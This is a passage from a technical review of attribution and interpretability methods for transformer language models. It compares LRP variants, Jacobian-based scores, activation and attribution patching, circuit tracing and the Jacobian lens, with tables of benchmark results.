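Most of the gain comes from handling normalisation differently. The same was true on nearly all of the nine datasets, as one would expect if the loss of credit in normalisation layers is the larger error.

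Treating the attention weights as constant gives the query and keys no credit. CP-LRP can therefore show how much a token's value contributed to the output, but not which tokens made the model attend to it. Removing a token also changes the weights of the remaining tokens. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 10. The output is 10, and CP-LRP credits each token with 5. If one token is removed, the softmax gives the other a weight of 1, so the output is still 10.

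### Splitting the credit for a product

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the paths through the queries and keys. It divides a product's relevance equally between the two quantities being multiplied. This equal split is the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, and the averaged multipliers for a product give the same result when ā and b̄ are zero. For normalisation, AttnLRP uses the same rule as CP-LRP.

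AttnLRP uses gradient × input at the softmax, which loses some relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by pointing out that a softmax over N tokens returns 1/N for each token even when every logit is zero. They treat this default output as a hidden bias that absorbs part of the relevance. However, a saturated softmax passes almost no relevance to the logits, because the rule uses the slope at the input.

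In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) show that both methods can run as gradient × input with a few modified layers. For AttnLRP, this means halving the gradient at each product. They say that such methods "linearize" parts of the model. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies attention LRP to forecasting models, describes it as input × gradient with "modified local Jacobians".

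Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA 2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They removed tokens from the least relevant upwards and from the most relevant downwards, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. Higher is better:

| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
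| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Achtibat and colleagues also checked how often the highest-scoring token fell inside the correct answer to a question about a passage. In Flan-T5-XL, which has standard attention layers, it did so for 94% of questions with AttnLRP and 91% with CP-LRP. In Mixtral 8x7b, it did so for 96% and 50%. They attribute the larger gap to Mixtral's gated layers and its additional softmaxes, which choose between parts of the network. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter more in models with more products.

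In vision transformers, the rule for the weighted sums made more difference than the treatment of attention. On one such model, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with a rule that favours positive contributions. AttnLRP scored 6.19 with that second rule.

Neither method accounts for every input to a transformer. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing rules leave out the positional encoding, which represents each token's position in the text, and therefore still violate conservation.

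### Agreement with leave-one-out effects

Splitting a product equally has a side effect when a network multiplies more than two numbers. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, demonstrate it with x_1·x_2·x_3 at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. One network multiplies x_1 by x_2 first, and another multiplies x_2 by x_3 first:

| | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 | Score of x_3 |
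|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (x_1·x_2)·x_3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, x_1·(x_2·x_3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, either network | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fall in output when removed | 24 | 24 | 24 |

AttnLRP splits the relevance of 24 equally between the two factors of the last multiplication, then splits one of those halves again. The attributions therefore depend on how the multiplications are grouped, which violates implementation invariance. CP-LRP avoids the split only by assigning all the relevance to one factor chosen in advance.

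To test this in trained networks, You and colleagues removed the softmax from a small attention model, so that they could multiply the queries, keys and values in either order. They trained the model on handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.79 between AttnLRP's scores for the two orders, where an invariant method would give 1. The softmax in a standard transformer prevents this reordering, so the experiment shows that the rule has the flaw but not how much harm the flaw does in practice.

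You and colleagues then compared the methods with leave-one-out effects, which they measured by masking one token at a time in BERT, a 12-layer language model. They also ran a removal test like the one Achtibat and colleagues used:

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal test | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
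| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on the short reviews in SST, and about equally well on the longer ones in IMDB. On removal tests, CP-LRP lagged behind AttnLRP on SST but was ahead on IMDB, although the paper's introduction describes it as lagging on these tests without limiting the claim to SST.

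The leave-one-out scores did worse on the removal test than either form of LRP, by a wide margin on IMDB. A long review may contain several words that express the same opinion, so masking any one of them has little effect. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a good standard for judging the effect of deleting one word, but a poor one for larger deletions.

You et al. argue that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes much of the gap on SST. When the logits are large but similar, they argue, the attention weights are nearly equal and the slope at that point is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. They applied CP-LRP's treatment to some layers at a time and found the largest gains in the middle and later ones. This is some evidence for their explanation, but CP-LRP also drops the equal split between weights and values, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two changes helped.

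### The detached Jacobian

Holding the weights, norms and gates constant turns every layer of a transformer into a matrix, provided that the layers have no biases. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, multiplied these matrices together for several open language models. The result, the detached Jacobian, contains one matrix J⁺_i for each input token. The model's output vector, from which it predicts the next token, is then

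y = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i

where x_i is the embedding of token i.

Llama 3 has gated layers that multiply Swish(Wx) by Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices and Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z). Golden holds Swish(Wx) constant and lets the gradient pass through Zx. In models that use Swish as an ordinary activation function, Golden holds only the sigmoid constant, so the slope is sigmoid(z). This equals Swish(z)/z, the slope in epsilon-LRP. Multiplying the matrices by the embeddings therefore gives scores of the same kind as CP-LRP.

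The final version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic, for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings did not produce anything close to the output. Computing the full set of matrices for an eight-token prompt took 10 to 20 seconds.

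This accuracy confirms that the software is correct, but it is weak evidence that the matrices explain the model. For any function f and any nonzero input x, the matrix

f(x)·xᵀ / ‖x‖²

also turns x into f(x) exactly, and writing it down requires no knowledge of how f works.

As further evidence, Golden decomposed the matrices into their strongest input and output directions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions to words such as "bridge". The trivial matrix above has a single pair of directions, f(x) and x, which would also correspond to the predicted word and the input word. The weaker directions and the changes from layer to layer are therefore more informative. In Qwen 3 14B, for example, recognisable concepts appeared by layer 25.

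### Reproducing an output and predicting a change

A single Swish unit shows how a slope can reproduce the output at one input and still be wrong about nearby inputs. At z = −2, the sigmoid is 0.119 and the output is −0.238. The table compares the two slopes there and uses each to predict the output at z = −1.5:

| | Slope at −2 | Slope × input | Predicted output at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid held constant | 0.119 | −0.238 | −0.179 |
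| Ordinary derivative | −0.091 | 0.182 | −0.284 |
| Actual output | | −0.238 | −0.274 |

As z increases from −2, the output falls, because the gate opens and lets through more of a negative number. The detached slope reproduces the output at −2 exactly but predicts a rise. The ordinary derivative predicts the fall well, but multiplying it by the input gives a number with the wrong sign.

Within a linear region of a ReLU network without biases, the same Jacobian reproduces the output when multiplied by the input and predicts how the output responds to small input changes. A transformer requires a different matrix for each purpose. Golden's earlier title calls the models locally linear, but the final version describes them as "pointwise linear" and states that the matrices will be extremely different a short distance from the input.

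Golden argues that this matters less for language models, because real inputs consist of whole tokens and there is little reason to explore the space between embeddings. But swapping one token for another is a much larger step than the one in the table, and it changes the attention weights, norms and gates throughout the model. The detached Jacobian describes how the output adds up for one prompt and may not hold for another, so a user who wants to know what a different prompt would do has to run the model again.

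### Scoring tokens with the true Jacobian

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep the ordinary Jacobian and drop the multiplication by the input. Let J_t be the Jacobian of the model's final vector y with respect to the embedding of token t. The user picks a direction v in the space of y, and the token's score is

‖vᵀJ_t‖

Each token's score is the largest change along v, per unit of distance, that a very small change to its embedding could cause. One backward pass gives the scores of all tokens. The scores are never negative, need no baseline and don't add up to the output, so they measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

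Liu and colleagues propose three directions:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen next token. The score is then the length of the ordinary gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the predicted probabilities of all next tokens the most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y without turning it makes the model more confident, so this scope finds the tokens that affect its confidence.

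They tested the scopes on six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to predict the last word of 1,000 English stories and of 1,000 translations from German. The researchers replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. More negative is better. These are the results for two of the models:

| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | Gemma-3 4B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
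|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.69 | −0.61 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Gradient × input | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −0.78 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −0.76 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −0.80 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients won on translation with Gemma-3 4B. When padding tokens replaced zero vectors, a scope came first or tied for first in all 12.

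The margins over the best older method were modest, between about 0.03 and 0.16 in the ten wins. More surprisingly, the two scopes that ignore the correct word did well on a test of that word's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole prediction are the ones its likely words depend on most.

Liu and colleagues also examined why Integrated Gradients often did poorly. In one example, Semantic Scope traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, while Integrated Gradients assigned most of the attribution to the first few tokens. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated almost entirely on early positions. Liu and colleagues link this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of their meaning. Normalisation probably contributes to the size of these gradients,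 since in the earlier example the gradient grew as the input approached zero.

This comparison seems to contradict Achtibat and colleagues, who found Integrated Gradients far ahead of gradient × input. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers combined the attributions within each token. An embedding has thousands of entries, each with its own attribution. Liu and colleagues scored a token by the length of its vector of attributions, which ignores signs, while Ali and colleagues define gradient × input for a token as the signed sum. Normalisation pushes that sum towards zero, as with 0.384 and −0.384, but leaves the length of the vector well above zero.

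## Attributing a model's output to its internal components

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal components. In a transformer, these include attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, the layers of neurons that process each token separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, use these scores to find the components responsible for a particular behaviour.

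### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a component's contribution directly. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and a second one with Beijing instead. The steps are:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run it again on the Barcelona prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt.
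3. Record how much the log-probability of "Spain" changes.

This is a form of ablation in which the second prompt supplies the baseline. The new value is one the model produces, whereas setting an activation to zero may take it outside its normal range. Researchers also patch in the other direction, from the Barcelona run into the Beijing run, to test whether a component is enough to restore the answer rather than whether the answer depends on it.

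Testing each component requires a separate forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so a 1,024-token prompt to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, gives 2.7 billion neurons to test.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects at once. Let a be a component's activation on the first prompt and a′ its activation on the second. Let M(a) be the chosen measure of the output, as a function of this one activation. The true effect of the patch is M(a′) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion around a gives

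M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

The estimate is the gradient times the change in activation. One backward pass computes the gradient for every component, so scoring them all takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this method is essentially gradient × input with a baseline. But the goal here is for each score to match the effect of patching one component alone, so the scores don't need to add up to the total change. The gradient is better suited to this goal than to dividing up a total. In the earlier quadratic example, its error for a single removal did not depend on interactions with other features.

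Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter, then actually patching the highest-scoring components. Patching reveals which scores were too high, but components whose scores are wrongly close to zero never get patched, so those errors matter most. In their tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most influential components with less computation than every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components.

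### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of wrongly low scores. One is the saturated softmax from the previous section. When a token already has almost all the attention, the gradient at its logit is close to zero, so the estimate misses the large fall in attention that patching the token's key can cause.

Their fix recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In effect, it uses a secant slope for the softmax, as DeepLIFT would, and tangent slopes for everything after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

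The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, ten times too small.

To prevent this cancellation, GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect stops the direct and indirect effects from cancelling in that pass.

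GradDrop greatly improved the scores of three badly underestimated neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, a sign of strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation does not explain why it was underestimated. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

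AtP\*, which combines both repairs, can still miss components. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of low-scoring components and use the results to set a statistical upper limit on the largest effect AtP\* could have missed.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. With δ = a′ − a, the error is

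M(a′) − M(a) − ∇M(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, taken through the rest of the network. A simpler correction, using only the curvature of the patched neuron's own nonlinearity, made the estimates worse. That curvature differed from the network's by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

A second backward pass gives Hδ without computing the full matrix H, so the leading error term is cheap to add. If the step is too large for one correction, the method can split it into several smaller steps. Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

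| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The names task is a standard test called indirect object identification. Given a sentence about Mary and John going shopping that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should predict "Mary". Attribution patching's error ranged from 7% to 69% across all 14 combinations of model and task.

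The corrections work well on names but barely help on facts. Here, Integrated Gradients follows a separate path from a to a′ for each attention head while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, an exact integral along that path would equal the true effect. An error of 64% therefore means that either ten steps were far too few or the estimate differed from the patching experiment in some other way.

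Such errors can mislead a researcher. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect 4.4-fold and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. A large correction relative to the original estimate can also indicate that the estimate is unreliable. On Pythia-410M, flagging estimates where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

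Errors in attribution patching can also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. Since errors on one set of prompts strongly predicted errors on another, a few real patching measurements can correct many estimates.

In some models, the estimates contain little information. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods on π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation between them (r = 0.089). Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the true effect was negative.

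### Integrated Gradients for edges

Patching can also test the connections between components, called edges. Each edge runs from one component's output to a later component's input, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching scores each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. Researchers use these scores to select a circuit, a small set of edges that should produce the behaviour by itself.

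Hanna and colleagues test a circuit by replacing the activations on every edge outside it with those from the second prompt. They call the circuit faithful if the model still behaves as before. The score is 1 if performance is unchanged and 0 if it drops to its level on the second prompt. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with the average gradient at five blends of the two prompts' embeddings.

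On subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", plain edge attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits until they contained 1,000 edges. It had given too low a score to an edge essential for the task, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP, while EAP-IG scored that edge highly. On the task of naming a capital city's country, EAP-IG's circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful at every size. But on the names task, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by actual patching passed 0.8.

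Averaging gradients over blended inputs also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. It has its minimum, zero, at the original activations, so its gradient there is zero, and a single gradient taken at that point would give every edge a score of zero. At the blended inputs, the gradient is generally nonzero.

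EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching effects, higher than the plain method's on every task. But its errors in estimating the size of those effects were not consistently smaller. This is probably because blending the embeddings changes activations throughout the network, whereas patching one edge leaves the other edges' activations from the first prompt in place. The average gradient therefore partly reflects a different intervention. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also notes that both methods need a second prompt that lines up with the first, which is not always available.

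### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference in activations but replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. The backward pass holds the norms constant, treats part of each activation function as constant, and halves the gradient at gates. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The table shows the correlation with real patching effects over 100 pairs of prompts from the names task:

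| Model | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP | MLPs, gradient | MLPs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The gain for MLPs in the GPT-2 models is very large. Results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, also improved, but RelP is still only a rough guide there. A high correlation also does not mean that the predicted effects are the right size.

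A modified Jacobian can predict the effect of a patch better than the true one because patches are large steps. It can do worse on small steps, as in the previous section, where the detached slope of a Swish unit got the direction of a small change wrong. Normalisation shows how it can do better on a large step. In the earlier example, dividing (3, 4) by its length of 5 gave (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a patch replaces (3, 4) with (5, 0), which has the same length. The first output rises by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1. The true derivatives, 0.128 and −0.096, predict a rise of 0.64. Holding the length at 5 predicts a rise of 2/5 = 0.4, which is exact.

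Holding the norm constant is a good approximation when a patch changes a vector's direction without changing its length much. Kramár and colleagues report that Nanda recommended this because activations from two prompts tend to have similar lengths but can point in different directions.

Jafari and colleagues did not hold the attention weights constant in these tests, so the gains came from the other rules. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of RelP that holds them constant.

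Jafari and colleagues also applied RelP to features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

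### Circuit tracing

In 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, which changes the model so that the linear account becomes exact for one prompt. It replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. It then freezes the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt, and adds a constant error term to correct for what the transcoders fail to reproduce.

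Features are now connected only by weighted sums, so each feature's pre-activation is exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, plus constants. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold each feature applies to its own pre-activation. Suppose a feature on an earlier token has an activation of 2, the attention weight on that token is 0.8, and the other weights along the connection multiply to 3. The feature then contributes 2 · 0.8 · 3 = 4.8 to the later feature's pre-activation.

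Turning off the earlier feature in the frozen model removes exactly 4.8. In the real model, that feature may also cause the later token to attend to the earlier one. Turning it off could then lower the attention weight from 0.8 to 0.1, which would also weaken everything else the later token receives from the earlier one. Freezing therefore explains what information moves between tokens, given the attention weights, but not why the weights have those values.

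*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of features. The attention logit is the dot product of a query and a key. If each of these is a sum of contributions from features, the logit is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query's token and one from the key's.

### Integrated Gradients between hidden features

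Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to measure how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. In *Interpretability*, the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, they argue for Integrated Gradients because hidden layers have no obviously correct set of coordinates. Suppose a layer's activation is (3, 4). In rotated coordinates with one axis along that vector, the same activation is (5, 0). They argue that the first rotated coordinate should get all the credit, since the second is zero.

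With a baseline of zero, the straight path runs along the vector, so the second rotated coordinate stays at zero and gets a score of zero. A path that first raises one original coordinate to 3 and then the other to 4 leaves this line, so the second rotated coordinate can get a nonzero score.

The post leaves the choice of baseline open. Zero is simple, but a sigmoid layer does not output zero when its input is zero. The average activation has a similar problem, because a layer's average output is generally not its output for the average input. With either choice, one layer's baseline may not produce the next layer's, and the scores then do not add up across layers.

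Circuits should also hold for many inputs, so the post combines scores across them by taking the root mean square. This prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

In the comments, one reader doubted that attributions need completeness and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. Another asked whether ablation would be faster. Ablation is faster for a single pair of features, but with 1,000 features in each of two layers, testing every pair takes a million forward passes. Integrated Gradients with ten steps takes about 10,000 forward and backward passes, because each backward pass from a later feature computes gradients for all the earlier ones.

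A related dispute arose in an online discussion of attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that uses gradients to help split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. One participant reported that gradient attributions, especially from Integrated Gradients, were almost identical to the effects of ablating each component. Another replied that gradient attributions predictably fail when a softmax saturates, but did not know how often this happens in modern language models. The first participant had not seen this problem on the toy tasks people had tried.

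In the RelP experiments, the correlation between gradient estimates and real effects on the same task was 0.979 for attention in GPT-2 Small but 0.006 for MLPs in GPT-2 Large. The estimates' accuracy for one model or type of component is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy for another.

### A test on sparse-autoencoder features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions for sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one with a hidden layer, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input (with a baseline) to score the features' contributions to the classifiers' outputs.

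To measure actual effects, they raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The table shows rank correlations between these shifts and the scores, first ignoring signs and then including them:

| Classifier | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The classifier's weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
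| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

The attribution methods tracked importance weakly, and none of their correlations with direction was statistically significant. For the classifier with a hidden layer, the methods agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

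In the linear case, the methods fail on direction because the sign of a feature's average score depends largely on chance. All three methods give a feature the score w(x − x̄), where w is its weight and x̄ is its average activation in 100 background reviews. The researchers averaged these scores over 2,000 other reviews from the same dataset, so the result is w times the small difference between two sample averages. If w is 2 and the feature's average activation is 0.50 in the background reviews and 0.49 in the others, the average score is −0.02, even though raising the feature raises the classifier's output.

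Scores for single reviews, which avoid this averaging, kept a little information about direction, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among active features. The test also compares scores that explain the classifiers with interventions that measure effects on GPT-2's output. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful", so the low correlations can't show how much of the error comes from the attribution methods.

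Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and checked whether the features whose activations changed had high attribution scores. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.79 when they added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, but only 0.52 when they deleted a sentiment word. They suggest that deleting a word makes small changes to many features.

### The Jacobian lens

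The Jacobian lens uses derivatives to read the contents of an activation. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It works on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Let h_(l,t) be this vector after layer l at token t. The method computes the Jacobian of the final layer's vectors with respect to it, then averages:

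J_l = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)]

The average covers 1,000 prompts and, within each prompt, every pair of tokens t and t′ where t′ is either t itself or a later token. To read an activation h, a program multiplies it by J_l, normalises the result and applies the model's last weight matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show which words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

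An older method, the logit lens, skips J_l and applies the last matrix directly. It assumes all layers represent information in the same way, so it often returns nonsense for earlier layers.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes a concept's general connection to a word with how the concept is used in that prompt. Averaging across prompts is meant to keep only the general connection. This gives one matrix per layer that approximates all later layers, whatever the prompt. The matrix can't predict the model's output accurately, but for this purpose it only has to rank the relevant words near the top.

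On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens returned words related to a bug in code the model was reading, and to the function of a protein given only as a raw sequence. When the model had to count to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

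Anthropic also invited a public review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, another language model. The reviewer found the interventions especially convincing. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to identify France first. Replacing the lens direction for France with that of another country can change the answer, and in the middle layers this worked better than replacing the direction for the answer itself. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate result.

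The review also explains why derivatives can work better here than a linear regression from the middle layers to the last one. Regression learns whatever usually accompanies a concept, including conclusions that later layers have not yet computed. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny increase in the concept, too small to trigger that further computation. Gradients are accurate only for small changes, which is a weakness when predicting the effect of a patch but useful when reading an activation.

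Much of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from including later tokens. In the paper's quantitative tests, versions limited to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

The reviewer expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses during safety audits, but also to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. Errors in its directions probably matter more for interventions than for reading, because deleting an imperfect direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening it adds the error to the activation.
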